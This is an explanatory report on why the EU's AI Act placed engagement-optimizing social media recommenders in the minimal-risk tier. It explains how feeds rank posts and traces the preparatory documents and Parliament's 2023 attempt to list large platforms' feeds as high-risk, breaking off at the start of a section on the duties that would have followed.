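# Why engagement-optimizing recommenders were judged low risk by AI regulators

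## How engagement-optimizing recommenders and risk tiers work

In December 2023 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), wrote in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* that recommender systems would get a "free-pass" under the EU's new AI Act because they present "only minimal or no risk". In November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's recommender system violates another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

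A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. The 2023 statement covered all recommender systems, from the row of suggested products in a web shop to the main feed of a social network. Most of the controversy is about engagement-based feeds, which rank posts by how much engagement the software expects them to get. Engagement means measured user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and watch time. A chronological feed instead puts the newest posts first.

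### How a feed ranks posts

Most large recommenders work in similar steps, described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower step then scores each candidate, typically by how likely the user is to engage with it. Many systems finish by adjusting the list as a whole, for example to keep one source from filling the screen.

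X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these steps in a real product. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. Each time a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. A weighted sum of these gives the base score, which further rules adjust. Under the code's default settings, a reply from someone the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its base score.

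In the notes to a newer release of its code, X (2026) gives the formula in one line:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)**

A neural network predicts the probabilities from the user's past likes, replies and shares, and the company sets the weights. A weight is the number of points a post would earn if the action were certain, and it can be negative. On X, for example, a high predicted chance that the user will block, mute or report the author lowers the post's score.

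An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a feed has two candidate posts. For each, it predicts three actions and the rating, from 0 to 1, that the user would give if a survey asked whether the post was "worth my time".

| | Like | Comment | Reshare | "Worth my time" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 15 | 30 | 0 at first, then 3 |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
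| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Ranking on the three actions alone gives:

- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.02) + (30 × 0.01) = 0.70
- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.05) + (30 × 0.02) = 1.40

B ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like A. If the company then adds the survey rating with a weight of 3, A gains 1.80 points and B gains 0.90, so A leads by 2.50 to 2.30. The order changes because the company changed the objective, not its predictions about the user.

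The survey answers change the order only if their weight is large enough. B starts 0.70 ahead and A gains 0.30 more than B for each unit of weight, so A overtakes B only when the weight exceeds 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. At a weight of 2, B still leads by 2.00 to 1.90. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it uses survey answers in ranking even if the order of the feed hasn't changed. A would also lead without the survey, by 0.13 to 0.12, if a like, a comment and a reshare each counted for one point.

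Real weights have been just as lopsided. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) reports that Facebook once counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like, and backtracked after critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of Twitter's 2023 documentation in which a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150. Outsiders can see in X's 2025 code which reactions the system predicts, but not how much each one currently counts, because all 30 ranking weights in the code default to zero and the company sets the working values elsewhere.

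"Engagement-optimizing" is a fair simplification. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes the core of the ranking formula as typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but the full formula often has hundreds of additional terms, including scores for the quality of an item. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One put the correlation between its predicted survey answers and the real ones at about 0.2, which is weak. Such terms can still change what people see. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding a predicted "worth your time" answer to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. The Commission is now asking TikTok for a change of this type, with recommendations based on users'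 stated wishes instead of viewing time, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

The word "objective" can also refer to several things inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the weights in the formula, the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, and company-wide goals such as revenue or the number of daily users. A change can hurt results at one level and improve them at another. When YouTube moved in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back over the long run.

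### Misspecified objectives and preference shaping

A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what a system's users or society want, so a system that pursues it well can do harm. Engagement is a likely example. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. They explain that the correlation can fail because people act on biases and poor information, and settle for what is on offer. Companies still rank by behaviour because data on it is plentiful, whereas very few users ever answer a survey, and because it works commercially. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform.

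The gap can widen when a system optimizes heavily for the measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, and the usual example is a school that teaches to the test, so that scores rise but no longer track learning. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2018 that the company's data showed people engaging more, on average, with posts that came closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later said they did not like them. A ranker that maximizes engagement will promote such posts, and will do so more reliably as its predictions improve. Such a misspecified objective differs from an ordinary fault because engineers have no bug to fix.

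Replacing engagement with survey answers narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The answers depend heavily on wording, and several workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. A predicted answer is also less direct evidence of the user's view than a real one.

Preference shaping is a lasting change in what a person wants or values, caused by what a system shows them. It differs from misspecification, though the two can combine. A feed with a bad objective can waste people's time or upset them without changing what they want. If it does change what they want, it may also alter the standard by which anyone would judge the feed. A user's reactions to today's posts become data for tomorrow's predictions, so a small shift in taste can affect what the user sees next. This can happen without the company intending it or the system planning ahead.

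A feed can affect a person in at least four ways, which public debate tends to treat as one. An example is someone who starts receiving a stream of dieting videos.

- **Exposure** is what appears on the screen. It has changed as soon as the share of dieting videos rises.
- **Behaviour** is what the person does, such as watching the videos to the end, opening the app more often or skipping lunch.
- **Opinions** are what the person believes or judges to be the case, for instance that a certain diet is safe.
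- **Preferences** are what the person wants or values. They have changed if being thin now matters more to this person than it did, and still does after the videos stop.

Viewing records alone can't show whether a recommender changed what a user wants. Someone who watches more dieting videos than last month may have developed a new interest, or the feed may have started showing videos that match an interest they already had. To show preference shaping, a researcher would need to measure what people want before and after they use the feed, compare them with similar people who saw a different feed, and wait long enough to learn whether the difference lasts.

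The distinction also matters in practice because changes in ranking affect some outcomes more than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes often alter what users say they have seen, but typically move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, so this is a small shift.) They also warn that these results don't prove platforms have no broader effects, since it is hard to extrapolate from individual experiments to a whole society.

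### The AI Act's risk tiers

*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk under the AI Act means the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance, rather than having officials estimate both quantities for each system. The tier determines which duties apply. The examples below are the Commission's.

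| Risk tier | What follows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A ban | Social scoring; systems that manipulate people so as to circumvent their free will |
| High-risk | Strict requirements on data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Medical devices; recruitment tools; certain uses in policing and border control |
| Transparency | A duty to inform users or label content | Chatbots; deepfakes |
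| Minimal | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters; recommender systems |

A system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the law's Annex III. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it. Powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate set of rules.

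In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of questions and answers about the law, the Commission describes the minimal tier as "all other AI systems". A recommender therefore falls into this tier by default if no provision names its use, and nobody has to show that it is safe. The 2023 press release, however, gave low risk as the reason the tier carries no duties. That claim needs evidence, which a system's placement in a default tier does not provide.

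Regulators do not agree on which risk tier recommenders belong in. The Bundesnetzagentur lists "recommendation algorithms" with chatbots in the tier with transparency duties, but lists personalised product suggestions with spam filters as applications without particular risks. The Commission's description of the transparency tier does not mention recommenders. The German page is guidance for companies and cannot change a system's tier, but its classifications suggest that "recommender system" is too broad a category to have a single risk level.

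The definition of risk as "probability combined with severity" doesn't specify how to count harms that are rare for each user but spread over a very large number of users. As a hypothetical example, if a feed seriously harmed one in 10,000 users each year, the probability would be low for any one person, but 4,500 people would be harmed each year across 45 million users. The definition allows an assessor to judge this risk as small by looking at a single user or as large by looking at the whole population.

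A feed with a misspecified objective also doesn't fit well with how officials usually describe dangerous AI. The Bundesnetzagentur says high-risk systems can cause serious harm "if they malfunction or are misused". An engagement-based feed that promotes posts its users regret seeing has not malfunctioned, and its operator is using it as planned. Still, the legal definition of risk is wide enough to include the resulting harm, because it does not depend on how the harm came about. If such feeds sit in the lowest tier, the reason is the lists rather than the definition.

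### The Digital Services Act

The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, four months before the AI Act. This law regulates online services, whether or not they use AI, and its definition of a recommender system takes in any automated means by which a platform suggests information or sets its order, search results included, as Meßmer and Degeling note. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, those that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks to such things as fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors, and the law names the design of recommenders as a factor. They must also offer at least one way of ordering content that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data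 to evaluate a person's interests or behaviour. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. (The AI Act also contains the phrase "systemic risk", but there it refers to the most powerful general-purpose models.)

### How the EU makes laws

Three institutions shaped both laws. The Commission drafts and proposes legislation. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, each amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both approve the same text. The Commission often helps enforce laws too, so the same body proposed the AI Act, described it to the press and later brought the case against TikTok.

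Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between small teams from the two institutions, in which the Commission also takes part. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, after a final three-day round of talks that the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) called a "marathon". Spain negotiated for the governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the trilogues.

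Both institutions then had to approve the deal formally. At that stage lawmakers vote on the compromise as a package, so an amendment that Parliament adopted in public can disappear in a trilogue without a separate vote to remove it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

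## What the preparatory documents said, 2018–2021

The idea of sorting AI into risk tiers is older than the AI Act proposal of April 2021. In 2018 the European Commission published a strategy on AI and appointed 52 experts to advise on it. They later wrote voluntary ethics guidelines and a checklist. That July the German government set up its own panel, the Data Ethics Commission, and gave it a year to recommend rules for data and algorithms. One of its 16 members, Paul Nemitz, was an adviser at the European Commission. In October 2019 the panel called for an EU-wide law on algorithmic systems and proposed a pyramid of risk levels much like the one the EU later adopted.

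### The German pyramid and its separate rules for media

| Level | Potential for harm | What the panel proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Duties such as publishing a risk assessment; checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, measures such as approval before launch |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, measures such as a live connection that lets supervisors watch the system constantly |
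| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

As in the AI Act, the level depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. The German panel also said that assessors judging severity should consider how many people a system affects, the operator's market power, and the harm to society as a whole, which the panel thought could far exceed the total harm to individuals. On this approach, a rare harm counts for more on a very large platform than on a small one, a point that the AI Act's definition of risk leaves open.

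The panel did not assign social media feeds to a level. It dealt with "media intermediaries", services such as social networks and search engines that stand between publishers and readers, in three separate recommendations:

- **Recommendation 65** describes some intermediaries as gatekeepers to democracy. It asks the government to examine a whole range of measures against the risks they pose, up to controls before launch, such as licensing.
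- **Recommendation 66** would oblige this small number of gatekeepers to give users access to a balanced selection of posts and information, at least as an additional option.
- **Recommendation 67** proposes lighter measures for all intermediaries, such as publishing information about how they select and rank news.

In the pyramid, approval before launch starts at level 3, which covers systems with at least significant potential for harm. The panel was willing to consider the same control for the most powerful feeds. It wanted the government to look at the option of a licence but did not recommend one.

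These three recommendations address the range of opinions people encounter but not what people come to want. An optional balanced feed would also leave the default feed and its objective unchanged. Two other passages come closer to the problem of engagement. The Data Ethics Commission listed "addictive designs" among ethically indefensible uses of data, alongside total surveillance. It also wanted operators to document their models, including their "optimisation goals", so that supervisors could understand them. An inspector could then see from this record whether a company had set its feed to maximize watch time, rather than infer it from the results.

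Officials in Brussels took up the pyramid but not the part about media. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the AI Act proposal, summarizes the German plan as a five-level scale from no regulation to a complete ban, without mentioning media intermediaries.

### Manipulation and the White Paper

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had addressed preference shaping more directly in February 2019. In a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, warned that machine learning tools can influence people's emotions and thoughts and change what they do, sometimes subliminally. The ministers worried that personalised persuasion could weaken people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. They acknowledged that researchers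 had not studied these effects enough.

The declaration put governments' concern in writing two years before the AI Act proposal, and the Commission cited it in the impact assessment. Officials therefore knew of the idea that software might change people's minds as well as make errors about them. The declaration is not binding and does not sort systems by risk.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI, a discussion document with options for a law, in February 2020. It proposed a test with two parts, and an application had to meet both to count as high-risk:

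1. **Sector.** The application belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector.
2. **Use.** The way people use it in that sector is also likely to create significant risks.

The White Paper gives hospital appointment scheduling as an example of a system that meets only the first part. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in the booking system would not normally endanger anyone. The Commission also proposed exceptions for recruitment and for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, which would count as high-risk in any sector.

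Social media was not among the example sectors. If the final list had followed them, a feed would have failed the first part of the test, and regulators would not have needed to consider its effects on users. Yet in its discussion of fundamental rights, the White Paper notes that online intermediaries use AI to prioritise information and that the design of such systems can affect free expression and political freedoms, a risk that the Commission's own test was likely to miss.

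In the public consultation that followed, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% had doubts, according to the European Commission. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it. The Commission kept the limit but dropped the sector test because it had concluded that broad sectors were a poor guide to risk. Court document-management software may be low-risk even though justice is a sensitive field, and a dangerous application can appear in a sector that looks harmless. After this change, a feed could in principle qualify as high-risk because of its use alone.

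### Wrong objectives in the impact assessment

The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which sets out the problem the proposed law should solve and compares the options, clearly describes a misspecified objective. The Commission lists "negative side effects" as a safety risk, after biased data and unusual inputs. These effects occur when developers define a system's scope of action badly and fail to consider the setting in which it will work. The Commission's source is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

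The example is an industrial robot "designed to maximize the work rate in a workshop", which could damage property or hurt people in situations that its designers did not foresee. The robot causes harm while doing what its objective rewards, because the objective leaves something out. An engagement-based feed can have the same flaw.

A regulator can notice harm from the robot more easily than harm from a feed. The robot's victim has a visible injury, and an investigator can establish when and where it happened. A feed's effects may build up over months and are hard to separate from everything else in a person's life. A feed can also cause harm in ordinary daily use, whereas the robot does so in unforeseen situations. The Commission did not make this comparison, and it discussed side effects under physical safety, which EU law already regulates through rules for machinery and other products.

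Task misspecification appears again in a footnote, where the European Commission grouped it with attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from). The footnote describes ways to misdirect a system that learns from rewards. There, the wrong goal comes from an attacker, whereas a company may choose the wrong goal for its own feed in good faith.

The analysis then omits the question of whether an objective is the right one. The Commission traced the problems with AI to five characteristics: opacity, complexity, unpredictable adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. The list leaves out badly chosen objectives, which even a feed with simple, well-understood software could have. The working definition of AI also treats objectives as given. Adapted from one by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it describes a machine-based system that produces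 outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

The requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, followed the same pattern. A feed could predict clicks accurately from good data, keep full records and resist hackers, and still promote posts that its users regret seeing. Human oversight would help only if the overseers checked more than the engagement figures.

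The Commission considered one requirement that would have addressed this more directly. Its expert group's guidelines listed social and environmental well-being as a principle, but the Commission left it out as too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. This objection has some force, because an inspector can test whether a system predicts clicks correctly but has no agreed test for whether a feed leaves society better off. The Commission did want providers to run a risk management system that would "detect and prevent unintended consequences", which could have led a company to question its objective. But under the option the Commission chose, only providers of high-risk systems would have had that duty.

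### Manipulation as something people do on purpose

The European Commission discussed manipulation in the impact assessment's chapter on fundamental rights, warning that algorithms which predict sensitive information about people could leave them "hyper-nudged towards specific decisions that do not align with their goals". The examples that follow are toys and personal assistants "intentionally designed or used" to influence people below the level of awareness, although the warning on its own could also describe a feed that keeps someone scrolling late at night. Much of the supporting evidence concerns voice assistants, chatbots and robots, including an experiment in which a group of robots put social pressure on children.

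The chapter also attributes violations of rights to the people who design and use the technology, rather than to a flaw in the technology itself. This is a reasonable view of who should answer for the harm, but it says little about intention. A company is responsible for the weights in its ranking formula even if nobody there wanted or expected their effect on users. A regulator who looks mainly for deliberate manipulation can overlook such unintended effects.

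The Commission's outside consultants wrote more plainly about feeds. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) warned that misinformation campaigns combined with elaborate recommendation engines "can trigger addiction and opinion manipulation". They said TikTok had become extremely popular by creating echo chambers around its users, and they mentioned Netflix's investment in its recommender. They described such practices as lawful "within reasonable limits" but thought the practices could leave users extremely vulnerable.

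The consultants' evidence for these statements was mixed. They cited a survey in which people's regret about apps rose with the time they spent on them, and a report linking screen time with teenage depression and suicide. Neither result shows that a recommender caused the harm, since unhappy people may spend more time on their phones. The consultants also cited contrary evidence from four German researchers, who had found that Facebook and Twitter users got their news from a more varied mix of sources than other people did.

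Renda and colleagues' best example of a wrong objective comes in a passage about discrimination. In it, an employer wants software to identify good employees and defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. Poorer people may live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic or unreliable trains. The software would then mark them down even if they did better work than their colleagues. The employer has replaced good work with punctuality, which is easier to measure, just as a platform replaces value to the user with clicks.

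The consultants described both harmful feeds and badly chosen measures, but they did not connect the two. Their general account of how AI violates fundamental rights attributed violations to "intentional programming" and the conscious decision to use a system, but it also listed several unintended violations, such as software that amplifies existing bias. The unintended violations are more relevant to engagement-based feeds.

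### Leaving platforms to the Digital Services Act

Every impact assessment needs a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the new law. In its baseline, the European Commission expected the risks of AI in general to remain unaddressed. For automated tools on online platforms, it expected the proposed Digital Services Act and its companion competition law, the Digital Markets Act, to set up a system that would "address risks as they emerge".

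According to a footnote, platforms would have to assess and reduce society-wide risks, submit to independent audits, let users see why a recommender showed them something and influence what it shows, and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. In the AI Act's own preparatory papers, then, the Commission presented the algorithms of large platforms as a possible source of society-wide harm that another law would handle.

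The Commission used similar reasoning at three other points:

- **Bans.** It considered prohibiting exploitative profiling and the micro-targeting of voters and consumers, which means sending people messages tailored to their personal data. It decided against this because the Digital Services Act proposal had dealt with the problem, and because data protection and consumer law already covered much of it.
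- **Transparency.** It considered a duty to tell people when a company micro-targets them, but found enough in existing laws and pending proposals.
- **High-risk uses.** The European Parliament had included electoral processes and political campaigns in its own list of high-risk uses. The Commission left them out because it considered them covered by the proposals for the Digital Services Act and for an e-Privacy regulation on confidential communications.

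Dividing the work between laws is normal, and two sets of duties for the same system can cause confusion. But the Commission's reliance on laws that did not exist yet was a weakness, even though it relied on them only partly. Parliament and the Council could still have weakened or rejected the Digital Services Act. The e-Privacy regulation never passed, and in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

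### How the Commission chose the high-risk uses

For systems other than safety components of regulated products, the European Commission set out ten criteria for deciding which uses were high-risk. It did not publish a score for a social media feed in its account of the method, so the right-hand column below only illustrates how an assessor might have applied the criteria to a very large engagement-based feed in 2021.

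| Criterion | Possible answer for a very large feed |
|---|---|
| How widely people use the system | Very widely, which suggests higher risk |
| Whether it has caused harm or significant concern | Concern, yes; the Commission's consultants had raised addiction |
| How serious the harm is | Disputed: probably mild for most users, possibly severe for a few |
| Whether it can affect large numbers or whole groups | Yes |
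| Whether it can cause several kinds of harm | Yes, if it affects both health and political rights |
| Whether people depend on the outcome or can opt out | They can leave, which suggests lower risk, though compulsive use would make this harder |
| Whether those affected are in a weak position | Yes for children |
| Whether the outcome is reversible | One bad recommendation is; a lasting change in preferences may not be |
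| Whether victims have effective legal remedies | Weak, since a user would struggle to prove what the feed did |
| Whether existing EU law prevents the harm | Partly; the Digital Services Act was still a proposal |

The criteria have no fixed weights, so two careful assessors could reach different results. One who put most weight on scale and on children would probably list the feed as high-risk, while one who stressed that adults can leave and that another law was coming would not. The last criterion refers to "existing" legislation. Read strictly, this excludes proposed laws, yet the Commission counted a proposed law when it left out electoral processes.

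To find candidates for the list, officials screened 132 uses from a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, along with others from Parliament's list, the public consultation and further sources. The main text explains why some of Parliament's candidates were rejected. Algorithmic trading already had detailed rules, for example, and military systems were outside the law's scope. The Commission considered existing law sufficient for brokering, taxation and emission controls, and the evidence of harm from AI in those areas too limited.

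Social media feeds appear neither among the uses that passed nor among those that failed. The nearest candidate, electoral processes and political campaigns, covers only a small part of what a feed does. The main text leaves the detailed results to an annex and does not show whether anyone assessed an engagement-based feed against the ten criteria and found its risk to be low. It does document a decision to leave platforms to another law, which is a different reason for omitting them from a list than low risk.

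The European Commission admitted that solid, representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, because the data and the means of monitoring were lacking. This makes it harder to tell whether officials left a use off the list because it was safe or because nobody had collected the evidence.

The Commission also considered setting general criteria instead of a fixed list and having each provider assess its own system. It acknowledged that this might catch high-risk uses that its own assessment had missed, but rejected the idea because companies would face higher costs and would not know whether the rules applied to them. The Digital Services Act proposal was closer to this alternative, since it required very large platforms to look for the risks in their own services.

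### What the April 2021 proposal listed and omitted

The European Commission's draft law, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), covered recommenders. Its definition of an AI system included software that generates "recommendations" using one of the listed techniques, such as machine learning.

Annex III of the draft sorts the high-risk uses into eight areas:

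1. Biometric identification and categorisation
2. Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity
3. Education and vocational training
4. Employment and the management of workers
5. Essential private and public services, including credit scoring and welfare benefits
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration, asylum and border control
8. Administration of justice and democratic processes

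None of these areas is media or online platforms. The only use listed under the eighth is software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, so it does not cover the effect of feeds on elections, although its name suggests it might. The fourth covers some systems that decide what people see, because it includes software for advertising job vacancies. The draft could therefore treat content selection as high-risk for job advertisements, but not for news, entertainment or dieting videos.

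The proposed bans also fit recommenders poorly. The European Commission proposed to prohibit systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A second ban, with the same threshold of harm, covered systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The introductory text described such systems as intended to distort behaviour. A feed that worsens a teenager's eating disorder as a side effect of maximizing watch time might meet the threshold of harm, but a regulator would have struggled to show either a subliminal technique or an intention to distort behaviour. For other manipulation of adults, the Commission again pointed to data protection, consumer and digital services law.

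The transparency duties applied to chatbots, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. An ordinary engagement-based feed met none of these descriptions, so it fell into the remaining group, for which the draft offered only voluntary codes of conduct. This would also have limited what national governments could do. In its impact assessment, the European Commission had said that the new law would shield systems outside the high-risk tier from diverging national rules, and had counted this as an advantage.

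The draft allowed the Commission to add high-risk uses later without a new law, but only within the eight areas. Since social media was not one of them, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law to add feeds.

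## The attempt to list social media feeds as high-risk

In June 2023 the European Parliament amended the draft to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The entry was removed during negotiations with the Council, which ended that December.

### What campaigners asked for

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, objected early that the draft left out the software that selects what people see on social media. Its paper *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) describes a person who sees only news items chosen to maximize engagement by provoking anger and despair, which is close to an example of a misspecified objective. BEUC also objected to the draft's limits on national rules, which the Commission had counted as an advantage. Under those limits, a feed exempt from the Act's main duties would also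 be exempt from stricter national AI rules.

BEUC wanted feeds to have an "appropriate classification" that would oblige companies to keep records and report to the authorities, but it did not explicitly ask lawmakers to add feeds to the high-risk list. The examples it gave of systems to add were software for setting insurance premiums and for collecting payments and debts. It also proposed a medium-risk tier with similar record-keeping and reporting duties, which might have suited feeds well, but the final law has no such tier.

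Digital rights groups mostly focused on the bans and on making the law easier to update. EDRi, a network of 45 organisations, wanted the bans to cover harm to groups as well as individuals, and wanted officials to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list. The summary of recommendations in EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) does not ask for feeds to be listed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also wanted the Commission to be able to add new categories, and to consider systemic risk when doing so, in *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*. In a joint statement, 114 civil society organisations (2021) called the draft's approach to risk "dysfunctional". The power to add new areas would have let the Commission list feeds later without a new law.

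The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote to lawmakers about social media feeds. In its *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), the policy researcher Risto Uuk cited evidence that Instagram's algorithm worsened body image problems among teenage girls, and said the company did not want to lose engagement by changing it. Uuk also described YouTube's autoplay as a nudge that exploits users' weaknesses and leads to "mindless engagement".

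Uuk asked for a broader ban on manipulation rather than a high-risk listing. The draft banned only "subliminal" techniques, which usually refers to things people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image shown for less than 50 milliseconds. Users do see the posts in their feed, even if they don't know why the software chose them. Uuk therefore wanted to delete the word and include harm to society among the harms that could trigger the ban. To keep this workable, he suggested using the Digital Services Act's definition of systemic risk for very large platforms.

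Intention was a further obstacle. BEUC wanted to remove the words "in order to" from the ban because they would require proof of the provider's intent. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's negotiators debated the word "purposeful" in their own version but kept it to avoid making the ban too broad. That version would probably not have covered unintended harm from a feed.

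Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that the Commission cited on badly defined goals, has argued that feeds can change what users want, but there seems to be no published statement from him to EU lawmakers on that subject. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports an address to members of Parliament in which Russell warned, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", but he was referring to the race to build superintelligent systems. The report also quotes Ondřej Kolář, who became a member of Parliament in 2024, so the address came too late to influence the amendment.

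The Future of Life Institute had also turned to other dangers by the time the final negotiations began. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), which advised the negotiators, opened with warnings from AI pioneers that advanced AI systems threaten safety. ChatGPT was released between Uuk's two papers.

The clearest request to treat engagement-based feeds as high-risk came from people who had worked on platform safety. In April 2023 the campaign group Avaaz asked members of the Integrity Institute, a professional network in this field, for comments on the draft AI Act. The institute's *Comment on EU AI Act* (2023) lists recommenders "focused" on user engagement among the systems missing from Annex III. The members explained that software which predicts behaviour from past behaviour can learn to target the people most susceptible to harm. It might send extreme dieting content to people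 with eating disorders, or gambling-like apps to people prone to addiction. They also thought a system's scale was a legitimate measure of its risk.

These comments are expert judgement and do not show how often such targeting happens. The members also linked feeds to misinformation that they thought had probably caused hundreds of thousands of Covid-19 deaths, which is much harder to establish than how a feed can find vulnerable users.

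### How feeds entered Parliament's text

Brando Benifei, a social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, led Parliament's work on the law. Their first report already added to the Commission's high-risk list, as members heard in a committee debate in May 2022 (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*). The political groups agreed on 27 April 2023 to the entry for feeds, as part of a wider deal.

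Press accounts differ on who was responsible for the entry. Euractiv attributed it to "centre-left lawmakers", but Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* that Green members had proposed it. Both could be right if the Greens suggested the entry and the social democrats helped to secure it.

Parliament adopted its full position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). The large majority is weak evidence of support for listing feeds, because the political groups had agreed to back the whole compromise without proposing alternatives, apart from a partial exception for one group on biometric identification.

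The new entry in the European Parliament's amendments, point 8(ab) of Annex III, covers AI systems "intended to be used by social media platforms" in their recommender systems to recommend "user-generated content available on the platform". It applies only to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms. The entry is therefore much narrower than "recommender systems" in general. The table applies the wording to familiar cases.

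| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The main feed of TikTok or Instagram | Yes | A very large social media platform recommends users' posts |
| Product suggestions in a large web shop | No | The shop is not a social media platform |
| Film suggestions on a streaming service | No | Users did not make the films |
| The feed of a small social network | No | The platform is below the size threshold |
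| A simple chronological feed | Probably not | Sorting posts by time does not require AI |
| A very large platform's feed ranked by survey answers | Yes | The entry does not depend on what the feed maximizes |

As the last row shows, Parliament listed feeds based on who runs them and how many people use them, whether or not they optimize for engagement. A platform therefore could not have left the list by changing its feed to optimize for something better.

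Lawmakers gave their reasons in the amendment's recital, an introductory passage that explains a provision's purpose. They cited the number of people on these platforms and wrote that the services "can be used" in ways that strongly affect "safety online", public opinion, public debate, elections, democratic processes and unspecified "societal concerns".

Of the four effects a feed can have on a person, the recital mainly addresses changes in opinion. It does not mention addiction, mental health or lasting changes in what people want, although "safety online" could be read to include some harm to users. The phrase "can be used" also suggests misuse of the platform, such as a foreign government spreading propaganda, more than harm from a feed working as its owner planned.

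Parliament came closer to the problem of wrong objectives in other amendments. In a recital on the definition of AI, it noted that a system's objectives can be implicit and can differ from its intended purpose. For example, a feed's intended purpose might be to show people posts they value, while its objective is to maximize watch time. Under another recital, providers of high-risk systems would have chosen performance measures mainly to reduce risks and negative effects. Both recitals would have been relevant to a feed on the high-risk list, though neither mentions feeds.

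### What platforms would have had to do

The entry would have brought the largest feeds under the requirements for high-risk AI. The right-hand column gives examples of how those requirements could have applied to a feed.

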